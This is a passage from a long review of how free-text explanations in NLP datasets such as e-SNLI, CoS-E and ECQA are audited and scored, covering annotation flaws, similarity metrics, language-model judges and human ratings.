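| Valid and non-redundant | The conclusion follows, and the argument needs every premise | 31.37% |
| Valid, but redundant | The conclusion follows, but the argument doesn't need every premise, or one premise simply repeats the conclusion | 31.37% |
| Missing plausible premise | The conclusion would follow if the writer had added a reasonable premise | 17.65% |
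| Logical error | The writer confuses "some" with "all" or "and" with "or", or reverses an implication | 9.80% |
| No discernible argument | No obvious extra premise would repair the argument, and there is no simple error to point to | 9.80% |

According to the paper's abstract, a majority of the explanations are logically invalid, but this is an average over the three datasets. The share of invalid explanations was highest in QASC, at 74.51%. In e-SNLI it was 37.25%, so most of the explanations there were valid.

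That figure probably comes from only 51 explanations. Valentino and colleagues describe samples of 100 per dataset, but 100 explanations would have produced whole percentages. The e-SNLI percentages fit counts of 16, 16, 9, 5 and 5, which add up to 51. With a sample that small, the true rate of invalid arguments among entailment explanations could easily be anywhere from a quarter to a half. The two annotators also chose the same class for only 75% of the e-SNLI explanations that both read.

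An explanation can be logically invalid and still be good, because most readers would find it tedious to have every step spelled out. Nearly half of the invalid e-SNLI explanations lacked only a plausible premise, and Valentino and colleagues attribute such gaps to people's habit of taking shared knowledge for granted.

Conversely, a valid argument can be a poor explanation. For a premise in which four people bandage a head wound and a hypothesis in which people bandage an injured head, the worker wrote, "People are bandaging an injured head wound," which is valid but uninformative. A valid argument can also rest on a false statement. To explain why a man who leans over a pickup truck is touching it, one e-SNLI worker wrote that leaning over it "implies that he is touching it". The hypothesis follows from the premise and this statement together, but a man can lean over a truck without touching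 it. The stock phrase "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", which Camburu and colleagues removed from the dataset as uninformative, would always pass a test of validity.

Camburu and colleagues counted a restatement of an entailment pair as an error, while Valentino and colleagues counted it as valid but redundant, so the two audits can't be combined into a single error rate. Neither audit shows that the human explanations are useless as references for comparison, but a model trained to imitate them may learn to give restatements as explanations.

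### Templates

The template filter caught only explanations built around the entire premise or hypothesis, and much of e-SNLI still followed recognisable patterns after filtering. In *Make Up Your Mind!* (2019), Camburu and co-authors listed the most common patterns for each label; Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 28 in total. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023) gives "X is Y" as an example for entailment and "X cannot be Y" for contradiction.

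Researchers disagree about whether template-like explanations are a defect. Camburu and colleagues originally treated them as incorrect because they repeated material that did nothing to justify the label. But *Make Up Your Mind!* calls the remaining patterns "a natural consequence of the task and the SNLI dataset". Wiegreffe and Marasović go further, recommending that researchers run a pilot study to see how people naturally explain a task and, if the good explanations share a structure, ask for that structure in the instructions.

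They seem right about the explanations themselves. The discarded templates only required a worker to paste in two sentences, while the remaining ones required the worker to decide what X and Y were, which is most of the explanation. "A dog is an animal" states exactly why a sentence about a dog entails one about an animal, and more varied wording wouldn't improve it.

The wording pattern of an e-SNLI explanation often reveals the label, which makes these explanations a weaker standard for judging those written by models. Camburu and colleagues trained a model to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right for 96.83% of the test pairs. A model that chose a label for bad reasons could therefore use the pattern that fits the label without giving a good reason.

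Second, explanations that follow the same pattern share many words even when one of them is wrong. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* describes how a program can turn "A dog is an animal" into "A dog cannot be an animal", which shares four words with the original but has the opposite meaning, by swapping the entailment pattern for the contradiction one. In a less artificial case, another model wrote of the firefighters pair that the fact that three firemen "are putting out of a subway station" doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. With "coming" in place of the first "putting", this explanation of about 20 words would have been correct. Camburu and colleagues gave it 0, but measured by shared words it is almost identical to the correct version.

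Models trained on e-SNLI explanations can also produce template-like explanations on other tasks. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite work by Brahman and colleagues, who found this in a form of inference in which new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion.

Some of the repetition may reflect the habits of e-SNLI's most prolific workers. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, models can learn such habits when a dataset has one annotator for every 100 to 1,000 examples. The corrected average of 86 explanations per worker is just below that range, but the work was divided so unevenly that e-SNLI is about as concentrated as if 275 people had written equal shares. If the same prolific workers also wrote many of the test explanations, a model could raise its score by copying their phrasing.

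### Duplicates in CoS-E

CoS-E v1.11 contains many duplicate explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" appears 529 times, "health complications" 134 times, and "this word is the most relevant", with its variants, 522 times. Together, these three account for about 11% of the dataset. According to Hase and colleagues, about 20% of the explanations belong to a small set of duplicates unrelated to their questions. They used v1.0 for their experiments because its explanations were better.

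Narang and colleagues complained that many of the explanations were low-quality or nonsensical, and they published two examples. For a question about what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer" and the explanation is "health complications". Other irrelevant explanations are not common duplicates. For a question about what a girl thought boys had, with the answer "cooties", the annotator wrote "american horror comedy film directed".

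A sensible explanation of the printer question will score close to zero against "health complications". If a fifth of the questions have references like this, every model's average falls by up to a fifth, and the gap between a good model and a mediocre one shrinks by the same proportion. The models' ranking should stay the same unless one of them has learned to repeat the duplicated explanations. If the copies are spread evenly, a model that answered every question with "rivers flow trough valleys" would match the reference perfectly on about one question in twenty, and on those questions it would score higher than any model that tried to explain the answer.

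A second reader would have caught these duplicates. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting explanations in two stages, with new annotators judging the first group's explanations or, better, editing them. Rejected explanations would also be useful as examples of what a model should not write.

### Do the explanations add background knowledge?

An explanation can be relevant and correct but still leave out the knowledge that connects the question to the answer. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens in CoS-E v1.11 and ECQA. One author read all 1,221 explanations in CoS-E's development set and recorded whether each added background knowledge and whether it revealed the answer. Three co-authors independently checked 100 of them.

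| CoS-E v1.11, development set | Adds background knowledge | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| **Reveals the answer** | 6.72% | 44.80% |
| **Does not reveal the answer** | 4.83% | 43.65% |

For a question about where in Spanish-speaking North America to get a great cup of coffee, the explanation "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" reveals the answer but also supplies a relevant fact. The explanation "Discount shop retail shop", written for a question about where to find a cheap book, only reveals the answer, "discount store". 88.45% of the explanations added no background knowledge.

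Sun and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers the CoS-E and ECQA explanations of the same 120 questions, along with the correct answers. They asked which explanations, if any, provided additional knowledge that would help someone answer. By majority vote of three workers, 85.8% of the ECQA explanations did, compared with 30.0% of the CoS-E explanations. Agreement among the workers was modest, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

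They then tried a less direct question. For 100 questions from each dataset, they wrote rival explanations that merely turned the question and answer into a statement. For a question about where adults use glue sticks, the rival was "Adults use glue sticks in their offices", followed by a statement that they don't use them in the other four places. Workers chose which explanation, if either, they would give to someone who lacked the background to understand the answer. They preferred the real ECQA explanation 73% of the time and the rival 9% of the time. For CoS-E, they preferred the real explanation 3% of the time and the rival 5%, and rejected both in the remaining 92%.

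Between 3% and 30% of CoS-E explanations supply background knowledge, depending on the method. The lowest figure probably understates the true share, because workers could reject a clumsy sentence that contained a useful fact. ECQA scores far higher on every measure.

An explanation can include more background knowledge without making a better argument. The ECQA explanation for the glue-stick question usefully describes a glue stick as a solid glue for sticking thin paper, but it rules out two of the wrong choices on the grounds that "Adults don't go to classroom and school", which is false because teachers do.

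Aggarwal and colleagues had found a similar weakness in the reasons against wrong answers. Three judges each rated the annotators' lists of properties for 100 questions, 50 of which all three judges saw, on a scale from 0 for "complete garbage" to 2 for satisfactory reasoning. Positive properties, which support the correct answer, received the top rating in 83.33% of cases, compared with 66.67% for negative properties, which count against the wrong answers. The judges did not directly assess the free-flow paragraphs, which sometimes omit a property.

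The reported correlations overstate how much the judges agreed. Aggarwal and colleagues correlated each judge's scores with the average of all three, getting 0.765 for positive properties and 0.748 for negative ones. But that average includes the judge's own scores, so three judges who scored at random would reach about 0.58. If the actual judges' scores varied by similar amounts, the reported figures imply a correlation of only 0.34 to 0.38 between any two judges.

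A different set of three judges strongly preferred ECQA to CoS-E, and this result needs similar caution. If a fifth of the CoS-E explanations are irrelevant duplicates, almost any text about the question would beat those. The judges called both explanations bad in 7% of the comparisons, and in 13.67% when they compared how well the explanations refuted the wrong answers.

When a reference explanation leaves out background knowledge, a model scores higher by leaving it out too. If the reference for the cheap book is "discount shop retail shop", a model can score well by repeating "discount" and "shop". A model that explains that such shops sell goods below the usual price will have more unmatched words and a lower score. With ECQA, a model may have to match the annotator's particular facts, including any that are false. Sun and colleagues also noticed that ECQA explanations always begin with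 the correct choice. A model that reads them can learn to pick whichever choice comes first, so the researchers shuffled the sentences.

### When the annotator may not agree with the label

All of these audits use the gold label as the correct answer, but people often disagree with it. When Hase and colleagues tried to predict the answers themselves, they matched the gold label on 70% of the SNLI pairs and 72% of the CommonsenseQA questions. They point out that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski got similar accuracy when they had people relabel SNLI pairs, and found that some pairs have a spread of reasonable labels.

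The pair about the hooded men shows how this can happen. Its gold label is entailment, which assumes that people who stand facing a camera are posing for a picture. One of Camburu and colleagues' models predicted "neutral", with the explanation that standing and facing a camera isn't enough to conclude that someone is posing. The objection is reasonable, since a security camera would also record people facing it. The explanation scored 0, though partly because it put the men in camouflage, which isn't in the premise.

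An e-SNLI worker who shared the model's uncertainty about whether the pair was an entailment had no way to say so. The worker had to explain why it was one, and the explanation would have looked the same as one from someone who agreed with the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite evidence from three language tasks, including natural language inference, that annotators can't be assumed to agree with the labels they receive. They also cite human-computer interaction research that recommends leaving room for ambiguity, because forcing people into a definite choice can produce inaccurate labels.

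ECQA's annotators could mark a question as ambiguous but did so for only 0.3% of questions, whereas Hase and colleagues disagreed with the gold answer on 28% of the CommonsenseQA questions they tried. The figures don't measure the same thing, because a person can pick the wrong answer and still accept the right one on seeing it, and because Hase and colleagues used the earlier version of CommonsenseQA with three choices. But the gap is so large that it probably also reflects how easily people can defend an answer once they are told it is correct.

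When a label is doubtful, comparing explanations with the reference is unfair to a model that reaches the minority view. The model may explain exactly why a sensible person would choose "neutral", but every reference for the pair was written to justify "entailment". Collecting references from three workers does not help, because all three workers received the same label.

### Different explanations for the same label

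People who agree on a label can still explain it differently. Suppose a woman is in the park, which contradicts the claim that there is no person there. One explanation states the missing fact, "A woman is a person." Camburu and colleagues point out that one could also apply this fact to the pair, writing that there can't be no person in the park if a woman is in the park.

People can also choose different facts. For the pair about the woman behind the swing, the annotator wrote that a child need not be a daughter and that a woman need not be a mother. Under the grading scheme for neutral pairs, either point alone would have earned full marks, so two workers could write perfect explanations with no argument in common. If the dataset contained only one of these explanations, a model that gave the other would lose marks for a difference the graders considered irrelevant.

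Disagreement between annotators is hard to interpret because two different explanations may both be good, or one may be irrelevant to the question. Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest that dataset creators report both how much annotators' explanations agree and how plausible people find them. Low agreement among plausible explanations would show that a question has several good explanations, and researchers could then collect more of them.

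## Comparing model explanations with the human text

The cheapest way to score a model's explanation is to have a program compare it with the reference explanation. A program can score thousands of explanations and gives the same result each time. Most of these programs come from research on machine translation and other text generation, where they measure how closely an output resembles a human-written text for the same input.

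### How similarity scores work

BLEU, the most common measure, counts the sequences of words that a generated text shares with one or more references. Let *p*₁ be the share of the generated text's single words that also occur in a reference, *p*₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to *p*₄. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. The score is

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

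where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the generated text is shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

If the reference is the e-SNLI explanation "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", one model might write "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is always empty-handed", which has one wrong word and makes no sense. Another might write "Someone who is carrying a stick has something in their hands", which is correct. BLEU would apply no brevity penalty to either, because both have 11 words, the same as the reference.

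| | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near-copy with one wrong word** | 10/11 | 8/10 | 7/9 | 6/8 | 81 |
| **Correct paraphrase** | 4/11 | 1/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating BLEU, so one explanation with no matching four-word sequence doesn't reduce the overall score to zero. But the paraphrase still lowers the model's score and the near-copy still raises it. ROUGE and METEOR, two other measures of word overlap, count matches differently but have much the same weakness.

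Newer measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. BERTScore matches the words of the two texts by the similarity of their embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021, *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*). BLEURT is a language model trained to give a similarity score directly, partly using Wikipedia sentences that its developers had altered at random. Either should give the paraphrase some credit for "carrying", which is close in meaning to "holds". They may still give the near-copy a higher score, because it shares ten of its eleven words with the reference.

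### Results on e-SNLI and CoS-E

Camburu and colleagues' first model chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. Its explanations scored an average of 22.40 BLEU over five training runs. Each test pair has three human explanations, so the researchers scored people in the same way by comparing the third explanation with the other two. The human score was 22.51, so by this measure the model explained the labels about as well as a person did.

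Camburu and colleagues read the model's explanations for the first 100 test pairs. The model had labelled 80 of these pairs correctly, but only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct, with partial credit for incomplete ones. The researchers judged BLEU unreliable for this task and relied on their own reading from then on.

The e-SNLI paper also describes two explain-then-predict pipelines. One used attention, a mechanism that lets a model refer back to individual words of the input as it writes. Both pipelines produced better explanations than the first model, but their label accuracy was a little over two percentage points lower.

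| Writer | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **First model (label, then explanation)** | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| **Explain-then-predict, no attention** | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| **Explain-then-predict, with attention** | 27.58 | 64.27% |
| **Third human worker** | 22.51 | About 90% in the dataset as a whole |

The percentages for the two pipelines may cover all of the first 100 pairs, including those with wrong labels. The pipelines would still show an improvement, because the first model's figure would fall to about 28% if its explanations were also counted over all 100 pairs.

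BLEU ranks the three models in the right order, so it is somewhat informative. But it ranks the human worker below both pipelines, even though people's explanations were correct far more often. One likely reason is that a trained model tends to produce the most common wording, and many e-SNLI explanations follow common patterns, whereas any one worker may phrase a point unusually. A model can therefore score higher than a person while being correct less often.

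BLEU scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. Narang and colleagues reported 33.7 for their model on e-SNLI. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (Schuff, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports 29.01 for the same explanations because it used a different BLEU program. This 4.7-point difference is almost as large as the one between Camburu and colleagues' worst and best models.

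Scores are far lower on CoS-E. Rajani and colleagues reported a peak BLEU of 4.1 for their explanation model and 0.8 for a language model not trained on CoS-E. They concluded that people and language models have very different ways of giving useful explanations. Their examples support this. For the question about where a hiker put the food, the annotator wrote "Backpacks are used on hikes" and the model wrote "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies". The two sentences share no words under BLEU, which treats "backpack" and "backpacks" as different. The model's explanation is arguably better, because it gives a reason for putting food in a backpack.

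The dataset is also partly to blame, because many of its reference explanations are very short or unrelated to their questions. Even so, Rajani and colleagues used BLEU, along with a measure of how well their model predicted the annotators' words, to decide which version to keep.

### One answer, many explanations

Two good explanations of the same answer can use different facts. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021), a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, gives the example question "Is the girl happy?" One person might answer yes because she has a big smile, and another because her team has just scored a goal. Both explanations are right, but they mean different things, so even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would give them a low score.

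Models trained on e-SNLI also give different reasons for the same label. In one pair that Schuff and colleagues used, the premise describes a man playing the accordion while happy people pass by, and the hypothesis describes him performing a mime act while angry people glare at him. One model's explanation for the contradiction was that happy people are not angry people. Another model's explanation was that the man can't play the accordion and perform a mime act at the same time.

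Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, compares writing explanations with translation. The source sentence largely determines what a good translation must contain, so two translators will produce fairly similar texts. A sentence pair and a label leave an explainer much more freedom. In e-SNLI's validation set, the longest of the three explanations for a pair averages 18.3 tokens, twice as many as the shortest. Abzianidze suggests replacing free text with structured explanations based on formal proofs, which a program can check more reliably. This would make scoring easier but lose the main advantage of free text, which is that people can write and read it without training.

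Additional references help, because a model's explanation then has more chances to match, but they can't cover every good explanation.

### How well similarity matches human ratings

Kayser and colleagues measured how far similarity scores agree with people's opinions of explanations. They collected ratings of 3,566 explanations that four models had written for three datasets. VQA-X has fairly simple questions about photographs, and Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) has harder questions about scenes from films. The third is a new dataset, also called e-SNLI-VE, which the researchers built by correcting labels in SNLI-VE, a set of image–sentence pairs, and adding explanations mostly from e-SNLI. Annotators first answered the question themselves, then said whether the explanation justified the answer, with the options "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no". The researchers discarded the ratings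 of annotators who got the question wrong.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between these ratings and several similarity scores. A correlation of 1 means that a score ranks the explanations exactly as people do, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

| Measure | VCR | e-SNLI-VE | VQA-X | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BLEU (up to four words)** | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.373 | 0.216 |
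| **ROUGE-L** | 0.050 | 0.131 | 0.399 | 0.238 |
| **METEOR** | 0.113 | 0.186 | 0.438 | 0.288 |
| **BERTScore** | 0.138 | 0.189 | 0.431 | 0.293 |
| **BLEURT** | 0.128 | 0.208 | 0.338 | 0.248 |

The similarity score with the best overall correlation, 0.293, accounts for less than 9% of the variation in how people rank the explanations. On e-SNLI-VE, the best measure accounts for about 4%. Some of the unexplained variation must be disagreement among the raters, which no measure could predict. But the same procedure gave correlations of around 0.4 on VQA-X and near zero on VCR. Kayser and colleagues suggest that VCR's explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing, which would mean that similarity scores work best for simpler explanations.

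Similarity scores that use embeddings, such as BERTScore and BLEURT, match human ratings somewhat better than BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases. Clinciu and colleagues found this when they asked people to explain diagrams of Bayesian networks, which show how uncertain events depend on one another, and asked others to rate the explanations for informativeness and clarity. However, people had written all of these explanations, and the researchers had removed those on which raters were closely divided. Similarity scores may do worse on the mistakes that models make and on borderline cases. *Chain of Explanation* (2022), which concerns explanations of why a post is hateful, found a similar order. The correlation with informativeness was 0.5 for BLEURT, 0.34 for BERTScore and 0.31 for a version of BLEU that counts only single words.

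These studies compare individual explanations, but developers mostly use similarity to the human text to compare whole models. Schuff and colleagues tested this use on e-SNLI by having crowdworkers rate the output of seven models on 100 sentence pairs. They collected 500 ratings per model for each of four questions, including whether the explanation was correct. The models' BLEU scores ranged from 18.84 to 29.01, but the ratings of the highest- and lowest-scoring models did not differ significantly on any question. Only two pairs of models differed significantly in how often people judged their explanations correct, and neither pair included the model with the highest or lowest BLEU score.

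A lack of significant differences doesn't show that the models were equally good. Crowdworkers can be careless, and Schuff and colleagues discarded 31% of the responses because the workers had finished in under five minutes. But a gap of ten BLEU points is large by the standards of this research, and if it reflected a large difference in quality, that difference should have shown up in thousands of ratings. The human reference explanations also ranked in the lower half on all four questions, so it is doubtful that models should aim to match them. Abzianidze cites Wang and colleagues, who found that BLEU correlated poorly with human ratings of explanations of why a statement is nonsensical. Hase and colleagues found that BLEU did not correlate with their leakage-adjusted measure of simulatability.

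### ECQA's choice of measure

Aggarwal and colleagues tested several measures before choosing one for ECQA. They took 100 pairs of properties, one written by an annotator and the other generated by their model for the same answer choice, and recorded whether the two meant the same. BLEU correlated least with these judgements, so they dropped it. For a second test, they had an annotator write 100 properties that meant the same as an existing one and 100 that did not. STS-BERT, a language model trained to score how similar two sentences are in meaning, had the highest correlation at 0.596, followed by METEOR at 0.477 and ROUGE at 0.218.

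Choosing STS-BERT is more careful than using BLEU out of habit, but the human judgements concerned whether two statements meant the same thing, not whether either was a good explanation. STS-BERT can therefore help when a model paraphrases the human explanation, but not when it gives a different good reason. Even for paraphrases, a correlation of about 0.6 is modest, given that an annotator deliberately wrote half the sentences to match and half not to.

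Aggarwal and colleagues' two models for writing whole paragraphs scored 62.5 and 61.9 out of 100 on STS-BERT. In one published sample, Sally spends money at a shop on fresh and frozen goods, and the answer is "buy food". The annotator rejected the other choices because they "are not related to spending money to buy something". One model wrote that "paying bills is not related to spending money". This is close to the annotator's wording, but it is false because it leaves out "to buy something".

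*Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) used human raters and found the same weakness on ECQA. BLEU and BERTScore matched the raters' judgments of grammar well, but not their judgments of sufficiency or conciseness. The raters approved of a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores.

### When the model's answer is wrong

Even a perfect measure of how closely a model's explanation resembles the human one would fail when the model answers wrongly. As Hase and colleagues pointed out, it would give a high score to an argument for the gold answer, which can't be the model's reason for choosing a different answer.

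Models sometimes generate an explanation that supports one answer and then choose another. Rajani and colleagues' pipeline did this on a question from the five-choice version of CommonsenseQA about where to store spare linens near your socks. The first model wrote that a dresser drawer "is the only place that you can store linens", but the second model did not choose the gold answer, "dresser drawers". The explanation would match a reference that argues for dresser drawers, although it contradicts the pipeline's answer. On the three-choice version, 43% of the generated explanations contained at least one answer choice, and only 21% of those contained the choice that the pipeline went on to predict. Rajani and colleagues took this as a sign that the explanations did more than point to an answer. It also means that when an explanation mentions a choice, the pipeline often picks a different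 one.

An explanation can also be useful when it differs from the human text. One of Camburu and colleagues' models labelled the pair about the three hooded men "neutral" instead of "entailment". Its explanation did not account for the men facing the camera but was otherwise sound. The researchers inferred that the model had missed this detail and therefore chosen the wrong label. If they were right, the explanation is useful because it shows a developer what went wrong. However, it would score poorly against references that support entailment, so a developer who chose models by their similarity to the references would be selecting against explanations like it.

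Some researchers avoid the problem by scoring only the explanations of correct answers. Camburu and colleagues did so for their first model, and Kayser and colleagues did so on what they call the simplified assumption that an explanation of a wrong answer is always false. Kayser and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy by the average rating of its explanations for correct answers, which amounts to giving every explanation of a wrong answer zero. Their best model was 79.5% accurate on e-SNLI-VE, so about a fifth of its explanations got zero regardless of content. This is reasonable for a benchmark that rewards good arguments for correct answers, but it leaves out the errors, which are what a developer most needs explained. Similarity to the human text still does not test faithfulness for the remaining answers, because a model can reach the gold label for reasons that appear in neither its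 explanation nor the annotator's.

### Language models as judges

A more recent approach is to use a language model to rate the explanation. The model takes the question, the answer and the explanation as input, and outputs a judgment of whether the explanation meets some criterion, such as supporting the answer. This may not require a reference, so the model can accept both the smile and the goal as reasons to think that the girl is happy.

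There is fairly good, though uneven, evidence that language models agree with people when judging explanations. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024), ChatGPT rated explanations from three datasets, on logical reasoning, misinformation and implicit hate speech. Its Spearman correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.502 to 0.849, and were generally higher for informativeness than for clarity. The lowest is about equal to BLEURT's 0.5 in *Chain of Explanation*, although the explanations and raters differed.

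Studies from 2026 suggest that agreement between models and people depends on the criterion and the subject. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared how language models and 12 people judged 24 explanations of why a computer program had failed. Agreement was high on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped the reader act on it, but lower on whether it was brief enough, which the people also disagreed about among themselves. The models were almost unanimous on the causal criteria. This consistency is useful, but it could also come from a shared bias.

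Model judges did worse in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), where several reached only fair agreement with a legal expert (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4). The explanations were passages taken from European Court of Human Rights case documents rather than free text, and judging them required legal knowledge. The agreement figures are uncertain because the study used only 30 documents and the models often disagreed with one another about the same document. Model judges will probably do better on inference and commonsense questions, which are much easier than court cases, but neither of the 2026 studies tested this.

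A good judge would therefore greatly reduce the problem of multiple valid explanations. It could also catch the mismatch in the linen example by comparing the pipeline's answer with the one the explanation supports. But it can't tell whether an explanation that supports the model's answer is the reason the model chose it. A more capable judge would detect more flaws in the argument, but its rating would still measure plausibility, as a person's would, because the text doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

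### Where similarity scores are still useful

Similarity to the human text can show whether training has had its intended effect on a model's writing. The rise from 0.8 to 4.1 BLEU on CoS-E is evidence that Rajani and colleagues' model learned to write more like the annotators. Similarity scores can also reveal complete failures. Before Aggarwal and colleagues trained GPT-2 on ECQA, its explanation of why Sally bought food ended by repeating "buy the food" 33 times, which almost any similarity measure would score low.

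Automatic similarity measures also save money. Developers may train dozens of versions of a model with different settings, and paying people to rate the explanations from each would be too expensive. Kayser and colleagues chose their settings with a combination of similarity measures and used human ratings only for the final comparison between models. This is a sensible compromise, but the correlations they report between these measures and human ratings suggest that the measures may often have picked the wrong version.

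Models' scores against the human explanations are comparable only if the models explain the same items and the researcher scores them with the same program against the same number of references. It also matters whether a model has seen those references before, since many current models were trained on these datasets and may reproduce the annotators' wording from memory.

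## What human raters reward, and when explanations mislead readers

People can judge a model's explanation without comparing it with a reference. Some researchers show people an answer and its explanation and ask them to rate the explanation, which measures its plausibility. Others ask people to answer a question themselves and measure whether reading an explanation makes them more accurate. Changes in people's answers show how persuasive the explanation is and whether it moved them towards the right answer or away from it. Readers may rate an explanation highly even when it leads them to a wrong answer.

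### Ratings and label leakage

Hase and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate explanations for 200 CommonsenseQA questions and 200 SNLI pairs. Each item came with five explanations in random order, one by a person and four by different models. Three workers per item each completed a form scoring all five explanations from 1 to 5. To catch careless work, the researchers identified some explanations that contradicted the answers they accompanied, and discarded the forms of workers who had not rated these low. This removed about a quarter of the forms and left 902, each with five ratings.

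The instructions described all the answers and explanations as people's work, and asked workers whether each explanation told them why the person had picked that answer. Workers could only judge how plausible an explanation seemed, even though the question sounds like one about faithfulness. They knew nothing about how the answers were reached, and the instructions told them to judge how well an explanation supported the answer, not whether it was literally true.

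Hase and colleagues then looked for features that predicted a high rating. They had a language model guess each answer from the explanation alone, from the question alone and from both. They put the three results into a regression, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others fixed. The strongest predictor of a high rating was a correct guess from the explanation alone, which indicates label leakage. It added 0.21 points to the rating on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 on SNLI.

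These effects are small for a five-point scale, and the raw averages for leaking and non-leaking explanations differ little. On SNLI, leaking explanations averaged 3.21 and the others 3.02. The gap was wider, 3.24 against 2.90, between pairs whose answer the language model could guess without any explanation and pairs whose answer it could not. Raters may be more generous when the question is easy, or models may explain easy questions better.

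The regression also doesn't prove that raters liked leakage for its own sake, since good explanations, such as the one about the stick, often leak the label too. The instructions told raters to mark down explanations that merely repeated the answer. Still, a developer who uses such ratings to choose between models will tend to favour explanations that give the answer away. The ratings were also only weakly related to the leakage-adjusted measure that Hase and colleagues designed.

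### Do people prefer explanations written by models?

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) showed crowdworkers an input, an answer and an explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported the answer. WT5 is a self-rationalising model that outputs its answer before its explanation. Five workers judged each of 100 explanations per source, and the researchers counted an explanation as correct if most of the workers approved.

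On e-SNLI, workers approved 90 of 100 explanations from the model and 78 of 100 from the dataset. On CoS-E, the counts were 30 and 16. With samples this small, the true gaps could be much smaller or larger, but chance alone is unlikely to explain either. Narang and colleagues single out the e-SNLI gap in their summary and describe the other results as similar, although the CoS-E gap is slightly larger. They attribute the CoS-E result to the poor quality of the human-written explanations.

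The model had learned to imitate the CoS-E explanations closely. When Narang and colleagues wrote some explanations themselves, theirs scored 0.51 BLEU against the dataset, while the model's scored 5.17. They suspect that the model had picked up accidental features of the annotators' writing. But imitation alone can't explain the model's ratings, since raters preferred its explanations to the originals. A model that learns from thousands of explanations may reproduce what they have in common and leave out individual annotators' mistakes.

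The raters judged the model's explanations against its own answers, which were wrong for about one in six CoS-E questions and one in thirteen e-SNLI pairs. A good argument for a wrong answer therefore counted as a correct explanation. This was a reasonable way to test whether explanations fit the answers, but the 90% figure doesn't measure how often the model gave a sound explanation of a correct answer.

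In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the datasets' explanations with ones written by GPT-3, a language model with about 175 billion parameters. They did not train GPT-3 on the datasets. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 questions with their gold answers and explanations, followed by a new question with its gold answer, and GPT-3 wrote the missing explanation. For 250 items from each dataset, three workers saw the two explanations side by side and chose the one that better explained the answer.

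The result depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. When the researchers used explanations from the dataset in question, raters ranked GPT-3's explanations above those in CoS-E but below those in ECQA and e-SNLI. When the researchers instead used 115 explanations they had carefully written themselves, GPT-3's explanations matched ECQA's and came closer to e-SNLI's.

The researchers also trained a smaller language model as a filter, using crowdworkers' verdicts about which of GPT-3's explanations were acceptable. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each item, and the filter picked one. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of judgments that favoured GPT-3, then the percentage that favoured the dataset. In the remaining judgments, raters had no preference.

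| Dataset | Examples from the dataset | Examples by the researchers | Examples by the researchers, plus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CoS-E** | 44.8 / 20.3 | 78.9 / 7.2 | 93.5 / 2.9 |
| **ECQA** | 34.4 / 52.7 | 45.7 / 44.5 | 70.1 / 19.9 |
| **e-SNLI** | 24.8 / 63.6 | 40.7 / 49.6 | 43.2 / 49.9 |

GPT-3 was the same throughout, so a claim that people prefer its explanations to human ones, or the reverse, means little without a description of the prompt. GPT-3 copied both the strengths and the faults of the examples in its prompt. When the examples came from CoS-E, it sometimes produced that dataset's stray sentence about rivers and valleys. The human explanations also vary in quality. Those in CoS-E are easy to beat, but the 115 explanations in the better prompts were also written by people, who took more care than the crowdworkers.

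### What raters approve of

In a separate study, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked workers about particular qualities of the explanations. The next table shows their average answers on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). The researchers included their own examples in GPT-3's prompt but did not filter its explanations.

| Explanations | Adds new information | New information supports the answer | Acceptable overall |
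|---|---|---|---|
| **CoS-E** | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| **ECQA** | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **GPT-3, CommonsenseQA** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **e-SNLI** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **GPT-3, SNLI** | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

ECQA's explanations added far more information than GPT-3's and supported the answer better, but workers found them less acceptable. This is partly because Wiegreffe and colleagues hid the wrong answer choices from the workers, so ECQA's arguments against those choices must often have looked irrelevant. Workers tended to say that ECQA's explanations gave too much information, and the researchers acknowledge that the study may have been biased against them.

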